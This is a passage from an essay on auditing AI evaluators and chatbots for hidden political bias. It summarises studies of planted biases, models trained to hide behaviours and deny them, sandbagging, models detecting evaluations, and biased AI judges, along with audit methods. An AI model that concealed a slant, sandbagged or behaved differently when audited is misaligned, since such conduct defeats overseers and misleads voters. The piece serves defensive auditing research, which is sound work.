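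Asmolov anticipates part of this by saying that his layers must keep disagreement separate from misinformation. But somebody has to decide which layer each claim belongs in, and that decision is a verdict on the claim. A disguised advocate could file party A's false claims under "contested interpretations" but file party B's under "verifiable claims" and mark them false. The system would need a rule that only evidence can move a claim between layers, however many people dispute it. A swapped-side test could check whether the system put the same claim in the same layer for both parties.

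## Can probing find a bias that was built to stay hidden?

A swapped-side test exposes unequal treatment only if the auditor swaps the right thing. That is easy when the slant is open. If a chatbot advertises its conservative principles, she can ask it a few hundred political questions and count how many answers lean conservative. If the slant is concealed, she has to find it before she can measure it, without knowing which topic it affects, whom it favours or when it appears. Whoever planted it may also have trained the evaluator to deny it.

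### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an evaluator is slanted on 1% of topics and the auditor picks her topics at random. Each question has a 99% chance of missing the slant, so 100 questions all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of touching a slanted topic even once, she needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 questions.

A tester may get a slanted answer and not notice the slant. The number of questions she needs to find the bias grows quickly if she recognises only some slanted answers, or if only some users receive them.

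| What has to happen | Chance per question | Questions for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She picks a slanted topic | 1% | 299 |
| She also recognises the slant, which she does three times in ten | 0.3% | 998 |
| She also poses as the right kind of user, one in ten | 0.03% | 9,985 |

She could detect more of the slant by running 20 swapped pairs on each of the 299 topics, or 5,980 pairs. About 4% of the fair topics would look slanted by chance, so she would get about 12 false alarms and three real cases. Running another 20 pairs on each suspect topic would rule out nearly all the false alarms. This would take little computing, but the assumption that 1% of topics are slanted is generous. If the slant affected one topic in 100,000, such as a single candidate in a county election, she would need about 300,000 questions to come across it once.

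An auditor with a good guess about the beneficiary can skip most of this work and ask only about subjects on which that person or company has something to gain. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits rarely detect a narrow loyalty unless the auditor already knows the beneficiary.

### Comparing answers with a baseline

An auditor who can't guess the topic can look for a change instead. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that other researchers had designed to detect the unauthorised use of system prompts. It has five steps:

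1. While the evaluator is still trusted, ask it a set of open-ended questions several times each and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the old and new answers to each question into two random batches and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
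5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches at least as different as the real ones, conclude that something has changed.

The shuffling shows how much the batches would differ by chance alone.

Kröger and Barkett tried the test on hidden instructions they had written. Some gave a model a religious outlook. Others gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it to let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it. One of these concerned "Spygate", Donald Trump's claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in his 2016 campaign. They also added a conservative Christian worldview to Grok 4's published system prompt.

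| Hidden instruction | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious outlook, three models | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Concealed conspiracy belief, three models | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian worldview, Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most encouraging because the auditor didn't need to know which subject the belief was about. The questions were about politics in general, not the conspiracy theories, but a belief about the theories had still changed the answers.

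But the comparison cases used the same system prompt twice. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a changed prompt, not that it can distinguish propaganda from a harmless edit. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a typing error in the prompt can trigger the test. An auditor who ran it every week would also get two or three false alarms a year by chance. After each alarm, she would need another method, such as a swapped-side test, to find out what had changed and whom it favoured.

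The test also needs saved answers from before the evaluator was slanted. It would suit a case like Grok's in February 2025, when an employee added an instruction to a system already in use. If an evaluator has been slanted since its launch, those answers are slanted too, and later ones will match them. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so their results don't show how well the method detects bias introduced by fine-tuning or selective sources.

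### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasoning may omit a factor that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for such omissions. An AI model reads about 30 sample cases and proposes attributes that might influence a decision. It then writes two versions of many cases, differing only in one attribute, and the model being tested decides each version. If the attribute has no influence, then in the pairs where the decisions differ, the favorable ones should split evenly between the two versions. The method reports a hidden influence when the split is significantly uneven and the tested model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ.

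The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt in one application as a decisive problem, but said good credit outweighed the same level of debt in the other. It didn't cite religion in either explanation. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A slanted fact-checker could likewise let a politician's party decide the verdict while its explanation discussed only the evidence.

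The search also found biases that earlier studies had not tested. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it. The researchers tested the method on deliberate concealment by telling one of Google's Gemma models to apply particular biases and keep them out of its reasoning. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because its checker misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an open mention of the bias.

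The main weakness is that the method can test only attributes the AI model proposes. Testing more attributes makes a bias on any one of them harder to detect, because the researchers divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the threshold for each is 0.05%, which a subtle slant might not meet.

A model can also avoid being flagged by openly mentioning the attribute that biases it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the method reported fewer hidden influences for Grok even where race still affected its decisions.

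### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind auditing exercise, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can then score the auditors by comparing their findings with the planted behaviour.

In an early exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity,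 were key to success.

AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess it. Some resemble disguised advocates, such as those that subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or express scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

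Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later ran the same kind of investigation in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), using a new tool that needs the model's weights. The last two rows of this table come from their study.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals | 44% |
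| Chat and the new tool | 59% |

The one-point gap between 58.0% and 59% means little, because the best black-box tool scored 53% in Shenoy and colleagues' own comparison. The 44% is more informative because it shows that access to a model's internals doesn't help much without a good tool for using them.

The best black-box method is to give the model unfinished text to continue, outside the usual conversation format. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so an outside auditor may have to ask the operator for access even to run this black-box test.

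A related tool, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, helps when the auditor doesn't know which users see the slant. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary chat would have had to think of posing as an Anthropic employee. With the tool, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could try the same tool on an election fact-checker and see whether it kept inventing undecided voters from one state.

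Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary questions often failed to bring out context-dependent behaviours such as the preference for Russia, so the investigator never saw them and couldn't identify them. On the hardest group of 14 models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

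Extra evidence sometimes lowered the investigator's success rate, which fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it received summaries of 50 earlier test conversations with each model. With the summaries, it asked the models about a third as many questions of its own and spent half of those runs pursuing suspicions drawn from the summaries.

All these figures overstate the auditor's ability, because she can make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior. An auditor of real evaluators must also avoid accusing impartial ones of bias.

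*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise that included innocent models. Two of the five models were "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below their ability on certain tests. The other three were innocent but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three innocent ones. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

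Auditors do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent jointly examine five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The auditors caught all three and cleared the two harmless models. The exercises are small and the tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that an audit method's performance against open misbehaviour is a poor guide to its performance against concealed misbehaviour.

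### What access to weights adds

Shenoy and colleagues developed an "introspection adapter", a small add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. To build one, researchers train hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, and then train a single add-on that makes every copy report its habit when asked. They can then attach it to any other model built from the same original. On AuditBench, it produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models.

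*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved this kind of tool by blending pairs of the trained copies to create extra examples, which kept the add-on from memorising the originals. The rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

Introspection adapters often report habits that a model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues tried theirs on the UK institute's two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers described sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models that weren't sandbagging. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbags, the probability rises from 10% to about 19%, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

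Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how quickly a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune it on blatant examples but adjust only a small share of the weights that training would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to need much less training to show it than one that doesn't. One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Adjusting 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as adjusting all of them. For two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

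With this method, the auditor doesn't need to know when the behaviour appears, but she still has to guess roughly what it is. Kane and colleagues detected the AuditBench models' scepticism about AI laws using examples that instead dismissed companies' internal safety checks. For the election fact-checker, an auditor could fine-tune one copy to blatantly favour party A and another to blatantly favour party B, then see which copy learned faster. An operator could offer the fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights. But Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and they chose AuditBench models whose behaviours were clear.

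Neither method can find a slant that comes from the system prompt or the retrieved sources, because the weights would be clean.

### Training data and user accounts

Training data can help the auditor avoid the coverage problem. If someone fine-tuned an evaluator to favour a county candidate, the auditor might need 300,000 questions to find the slant in its answers, but she could find it in minutes by searching the fine-tuning examples for candidates' names. However, she depends on the operator to hand over all the data, and a dishonest operator could leave out the incriminating files.

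Ordinary user accounts show what the public receives, including the effects of the current system prompt, live sources and each user's location and history. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't emerge in controlled tests. However, a sample of accounts can miss a bias that only a few users see. If an evaluator showed its slant to 1% of users, a random sample of 160 accounts, the number in the Princeton election study, would include none of those users about 20% of the time.

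### Why announced audits prove less

An operator who knows when an audit is coming can remove the bias beforehand. Deleting an instruction such as "go easy on party A" from a system prompt takes minutes, as does restoring it afterward. If a disguised advocate can pass an announced audit as easily as an impartial evaluator, the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass about which one she has tested.

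The model may also behave differently during an audit. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Unannounced tests should therefore look like everyday use, with ordinary accounts and naturally worded questions spread over several weeks.

An auditor can also miss a bias by testing at the wrong time. Suppose an operator switched on a slant only for the ten days before an election. An auditor who tested on ten random days of the year would miss it about three-quarters of the time, so she should do most of her testing just before the election.

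Announced audits are still necessary, because nobody can inspect weights or training data without the operator's cooperation. The auditor can also check the public version against the copy she inspects. She can ask both the same questions, using ordinary accounts for the public one, and apply Kröger and Barkett's test to their answers, with the inspected copy as the baseline. A significant difference wouldn't prove that the operator had cheated, since the public version might have a newer prompt or access to live search. But the operator would have to explain why voters were using a different evaluator from the one that passed the audit.

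## Can one AI model judge whether another is impartial?

Auditors use AI judges because people can't read enough answers. Anthropic's swapped-side test produces 1,350 pairs of answers per model, so testing six models means comparing 8,100 pairs. At four minutes a pair, one person would need 540 hours. Anthropic used to run the test by hand and says this would take too much labour at this scale.

An AI judge receives the answers and a rubric that explains what to look for and how to score it. It may score one answer at a time, compare two or rank several. In Abboud and colleagues' test of paired war scenarios, Claude scored five kinds of difference between the answers from 0 to 3. It had to quote both answers to support each score and name the country that any difference favoured.

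Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether the answers were even-handed in 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. Much of the models' agreement could be due to chance. Roughly nine pairs in ten passed the test, and two judges that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even agreement beyond chance wouldn't show that either judge is right.

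### Errors that have nothing to do with politics

Many AI judges prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Better writing can't explain the gap, because the judges were ranking the same answers.

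*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for models of the same family. It tested four families of older open-weight models, and each family's judge favored models from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, and adjusting for that predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. A model judging political answers might likewise favor those phrased as it would have phrased them.

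Other tests have found little or no self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on risks to children, reports no strong pattern of it among leading models, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in the three families it checked. *Corporate Loyalty* tested whether judges favored their own companies and found no significant effect for any of the seven it tested. Self-preference seems to depend on the task, so an auditor should measure it on her own material.

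The order of the answers can matter more than who wrote them. When Awuni and colleagues showed judges the same two answers in reverse order, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, though this also discards any real preference the judge had. Length can mislead judges too. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers still scored well after researchers attached them to unrelated questions.

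A judge's instructions can also make it more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models rate 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and varied only a short note about the consequences. Two versions of the note said that low scores would lead to the rated model's retraining or shutdown. A third said that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The researchers highlight one judge whose "unsafe" verdicts on borderline responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3% with the release note, which they had expected to make judges stricter.

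The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues put it at about three points, but their detailed results average 2.7 points on one safety benchmark and 0.5 on the other. One judge writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal the error. An auditor can avoid the error by leaving the consequences out of the instructions, though a company that audits its own model might prefer to leave them in.

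### When the judge shares the slant

The closer a judge model's standard of neutrality is to an evaluator's slant, the less of that slant it will report. A judge trained on much the same text as the election fact-checker might not flag a report that says party A's politician "notes" a fall in rents and party B's politician "claims" credit for it.

A judge model's bias does less harm when the auditor only wants to measure a difference. If the judge scores every answer one point too far towards party B, the error cancels out when the auditor compares two models, or one model before and after an update. Such an error would also cancel out in the Princeton comparison of ChatGPT with memory on and off, but it would remain in a test of whether a single model is neutral.

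Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The judges were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Three such judges provide about as much independent evidence as:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 judges.

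*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent judges on a reading task. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

None of these tasks was political, so the figures don't measure how closely models' political errors are correlated. But most models lean the same way on political questionnaires, which is a reason to expect them to share political errors too.

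Comparisons with human raters look more reassuring. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o's ratings of partisan slant in news segments and the average ratings of three trained research assistants. Fu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the ratings of a panel of three AI judges and those of three volunteers from their lab on 100 chatbot answers. Television news may be easier to judge because its slant is often more obvious.

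Neither figure settles the question of shared slant. Three people are too few to represent both parties. More importantly, a correlation shows whether the judge puts answers in the same order as people do, but not whether it puts the centre in the same place. A judge that rated every answer one point further to the right than people did would still have a correlation of 1. An auditor should therefore also compare the judge's average rating with those of Republicans and Democrats. The large sets of ratings from both sides collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and by Stray, would be a good place to start.

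### How well do the safeguards work?

A common precaution is to use judges from several companies and hide which model wrote each answer. *ContextAdapt* (2026), for example, uses three judges from OpenAI, Google and Cohere and takes the median or majority verdict. Combining verdicts limits any one judge's influence, but hiding names does little to reduce self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the preference appeared even when names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. The judges may be responding to a familiar style, which hiding names does not remove.

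Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, found a clearer benefit, with errors correlating at 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Even so, its 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing companies. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90% to 91.5%.

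Abboud and colleagues chose Claude as the judge because they weren't testing any Anthropic model, then had a model from another family rescore every pair. They also hid the countries' names from the judge in one check, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. The main conclusions held up under these checks.

Rescoring can also show how much a result depends on the judge. Phan and colleagues repeated their test of covert political bias with four judges and say that the ranking of models stayed the same. Their specially trained Qwen model did come first every time, but on Sentiment Consistency, GPT-5.5 ranked third of the six commercial models when it was the judge and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

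Using one judge for training and another for testing guards against a model learning to exploit the training judge's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave a piece of software 4 out of 5 when a human expert gave it 2, and warns that training can exploit any error that always runs in the same direction. If a judge overlooks one-sided caveats, for example, a model trained on its scores could learn to write more of them. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen with Gemini as the judge, and its Sentiment Consistency rose by 39 points when scored by Gemini, 41 by GPT-5.5, 37 by Claude and 25 by DeepSeek. So Qwen had learned more than how to score well with Gemini, although all four judges could still share a slant.

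### Calibrating on texts of known slant

To find where a judge puts the centre, an auditor can give it texts whose slant she already knows. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, did this with Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because they had leaned differently in early tests. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the judges gave these average scores:

| Text | Average score |
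| --- | --- |
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges easily told the three texts apart, but they all placed the balanced one left of centre and gave it very similar scores. If they simply shared a left slant, they would have read the balanced text as right-leaning, because it would have been to the right of their own centre.

The rubric may be to blame. It scores ten values, half liberal and half conservative, and seems to count nuance as liberal and moral certainty as conservative. A balanced text would then earn points for the left just by being nuanced. Three judges with different politics could all make this mistake because they followed the same rubric. Or the "balanced" text may really have leaned left.

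Calibration therefore depends on the quality of the texts. Phan and colleagues' training method scored each answer against a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by Gemini, which was also the judge. They acknowledge that if the examples were lopsided, the trained model would learn a lopsided idea of balance, and they suggest using texts that people have written and labelled.

### Why consensus can fail

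Some methods go further and adjust the judges' ratings so that they agree more closely. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten judges that compare answers in pairs and give each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A small neural network then adjusts how much each comparison counts, partly according to how closely the two answers resemble what the judge would have written. The network learns to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. Training uses no human ratings, yet the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

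This works when the judges have different biases, which partly cancel out. Some of the ten judges overrated their own answers by as much as 56%, while others underrated theirs by up to 21%. Zhang and colleagues admit that if most judges share a bias, their method may reinforce it.

For example, suppose three judges score answers from −3 (strongly favours party B) to +3 (strongly favours party A). Judges 1 and 2 both lean towards A, so they score every answer one point too far towards B. Judge 3 is accurate.

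| Answer | True slant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly favours A | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Balanced | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |

The median verdict is that the slanted answer is neutral and the balanced one favours B. Judge 3 assesses both answers correctly but is outvoted each time.

If a consensus method moves all three judges to the mean, they all give the first answer +0.33 and the disagreement disappears. Their errors go from 1, 1 and 0 to 0.67 each, so the total is still 2. The two slanted judges are now a little more accurate, but the accurate judge is now wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the total error won't grow, but as this example shows, it may not shrink either.

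If judge 2 had leaned towards B instead, the scores for the first answer would have been 0, +2 and +1, and both the median and the mean would have been correct. An auditor should therefore look for judges with opposite slants, which is harder than finding judges from different companies. She should also publish each judge's score, because a judge who disagrees with all the others may be the accurate one.

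### Who checks the judge?

Adding another AI model to check the judge doesn't solve the problem if that model shares the judge's slant. People still have to rate some of the answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no method of correcting a judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This is a particular problem for audits of the newest models, since there may be no stronger model to judge them.

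The auditor can run a swapped-side test on the judge without human ratings. She takes a pair of answers about two invented politicians, swaps the party names and asks for a new score. If the judge first scored the pair as favouring party A by one point, it should now score it as favouring party B by one point. This test would catch a judge that protects one party by name, but it would miss one that treats a party's vocabulary as neutral, because the swap doesn't change the vocabulary.

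For that, she needs people from both parties, but not for every answer. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the people's average score varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point. To measure the average gap to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, she needs:

(1.96 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 384 pairs.

If three supporters of each party spent four minutes on each pair, this would take 154 hours of work, compared with 3,240 hours for all 8,100 pairs. She can then correct the judge's scores for the other pairs, provided the sample covers the same topics. A judge might be fair on taxes but slanted on immigration, so she should check the gap separately for any topic central to her conclusion.

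The human raters have slants too, and supporters of the two parties may disagree about where the centre is. If Republicans place an answer one point to the left and Democrats place it one point to the right, an average of zero would hide the disagreement, so the auditor should report both figures. She can reasonably stop checking once she has published the answers, the rubric, the judge's scores and each party's ratings, and she doesn't need a further panel to decide which party is correct. A supporter of party B who distrusts the judge could read 50 randomly chosen pairs and count how often she disagrees with it.

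## What can ownership, disclosure and technical records prove?

Records can sometimes show whether anybody intended a slant, which answers alone can't do. An instruction to "go easy on party A" in the election fact-checker's system prompt would prove that someone did.

A clean record proves much less than an incriminating one. A harmless system prompt, for example, rules out only one of the five ways slant can enter. Provenance can show who made an evaluator and which version is running, but not that it is fair.

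| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership and funding | Who could order a slant | Whether anyone did |
| Behaviour policy | What the operator promised | Whether the model behaves that way |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions, if the published text is the real one | What the model learned in training |
| Training-data documentation | Which sources the developer admits to using | Files left out, and the effect on answers |
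| Signed model file | That the file is the one the signer released | Whether the signer is honest |
| Hardware or cryptographic proof | That the audited version produced an answer | Whether the audited version is fair |

### Ownership and funding

Knowing the owner tells an auditor which subjects to test first. It also affects how much suspicion a set of verdicts deserves. In the earlier example, one evaluator in ten was an advocate for party A, so one that sided with A in eight close calls out of ten had a 37% chance of being an advocate. But suppose party A funds the evaluator, and half of all evaluators with such funding are advocates. The odds then start at 1, and the same record multiplies them by 5.3:

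5.3 / (1 + 5.3) ≈ 84%.

The figure of "half" is the weak point because nobody has counted party-funded evaluators. An auditor who dislikes party A could choose a high starting figure and find against the evaluator on little evidence.

A chatbot's answers don't always match its owner's politics, either. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, scored left of centre in the Brookings quizzes. Ownership records can also be missing, as NPR found when it tried to learn who ran the Kalamazoo Beacon.

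### Policies, prompts and training data

Several developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. Such a policy helps an auditor if it contains a promise she can test, such as a promise to treat both parties' claims alike. A swapped-side test can show that the operator broke that promise. Slogans are harder to test. For example, it is hard to imagine a result that would prove a model wasn't seeking the truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American digital rights groups, note that xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic markets Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

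A published system prompt is better evidence because it contains the operator's instructions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its co-signers argue that publishing it is little burden, since the text already exists. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. They also cite a review that found researchers make contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve, so a balanced prompt doesn't guarantee balanced answers.

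An operator could also publish one prompt and use another. The unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt show that this is a real concern. An outsider can partly check for it by giving the same model the published prompt through the developer API, then using Kröger and Barkett's test to compare its answers with those of the public product.

Training-data documentation can reveal influences that an auditor might never find by questioning the model. Waight and colleagues could look for Chinese state media in CulturaX because anyone can search that dataset. Commercial developers usually publish only a summary, often in a "model card", which EFF and its co-signers compare to a nutrition label. A summary that lists only the largest sources will miss small ones that still affect the model, such as the 6,400 articles that shifted Llama's answers.

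Even full access doesn't guarantee detection. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned a dataset. AI systems then reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation only 6% of the time.

### Signed model files

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs to know that the files are the originals. The publisher can run them through a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The publisher then signs the string with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

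In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Apart from the planted falsehood, the model behaved almost normally. If EleutherAI had signed its files, a careful user could have noticed that the copy lacked the signature. GFCN's name is also one letter away from the IFCN's, and relies on readers missing the difference.

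A signature ties a file of model weights to the signer's key, but it doesn't show whether the weights are slanted. The operator of a disguised advocate can sign slanted weights as easily as impartial ones, though doing so would make them harder to disown later.

### Is the audited model the one that answers?

Most people use a model through a website or an app, while auditors often test it through its programming interface, the connection developers use to build products. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that a model reached through a programming interface differs from the consumer product. An audit done through that interface can therefore miss a slant that ordinary users see.

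Even models with the same name can differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money, which could explain the differences without any intent to deceive. But users of those services still weren't getting quite the model that others had tested.

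Remote attestation is a way to prove which version is running. It uses a processor with a protected area that the server's other software can't alter, and works like this:

1. The auditor tests a complete package, consisting of the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the program that runs them. She publishes its hash.
2. The operator loads the package into the protected area.
3. When a user connects, her device sends a new random number. The chip hashes what the operator has loaded, then signs the hash and the number together with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old certificate.
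4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.
5. The device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Without this step, the operator could show a certificate from an honest machine and send answers from a different one.

The hardware for this exists, and it's fast enough. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical queries by less than 7%. Apple already uses a similar scheme to protect privacy, in which its devices send certain AI requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Some small companies host open-weight models this way, but the operators of the most popular chatbots don't appear to let users check the weights and system prompt behind an answer.

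The main weakness is physical access. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that an attacker who connects equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory can extract the secret signing keys and use them to forge certificates. Cloud customers usually trust the data centre's owner to keep attackers out, but here the owner may be the suspect. The scheme is therefore much more convincing if an independent company runs the machines.

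With a cryptographic proof, checkers don't have to trust the hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. It then produces a "zero-knowledge" proof with each answer, showing that the committed weights give this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built such a system, *zkLLM*. Proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, but the proof was smaller than many photographs.

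Voters won't wait 15 minutes for each verdict, and the leading models are much larger. Spot checks are more realistic. The operator would commit to every answer when giving it, and an auditor would later demand proofs for a random sample. If the operator had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 299 would catch at least one with 95% probability. This works only if the operator can't predict which answers the auditor will choose.

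Neither method covers search results, which change by the hour and so can't be audited in advance. More importantly, both methods would work just as well for a slanted evaluator. If the auditor had tested the fact-checker with "go easy on party A" in its prompt and missed the slant, every later proof would correctly confirm that voters were getting that version.

### Who labels the sources?

Readers can use labels to learn where an evaluator got its information. Journalists at NewsGuard, whose chatbot audits appear above, score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. A site gets 7.5 points for disclosing its ownership and financing, 5 for revealing who is in charge and 5 for naming its authors, so a site that hid all three could still score 82.5. Readers who want to know who is behind a site should therefore look at those criteria separately.

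Conservatives have long complained that NewsGuard favours left-leaning outlets. Lower average scores for right-leaning sites can't prove this, for the same reason that PolitiFact's lopsided record can't prove bias. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) found that NewsGuard largely agreed with other expert raters. This agreement is better evidence against carelessness than against political bias, because the experts could share a slant. Politically balanced panels like Mosleh's answer the complaint better.

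The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into NewsGuard in 2025. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its speech.

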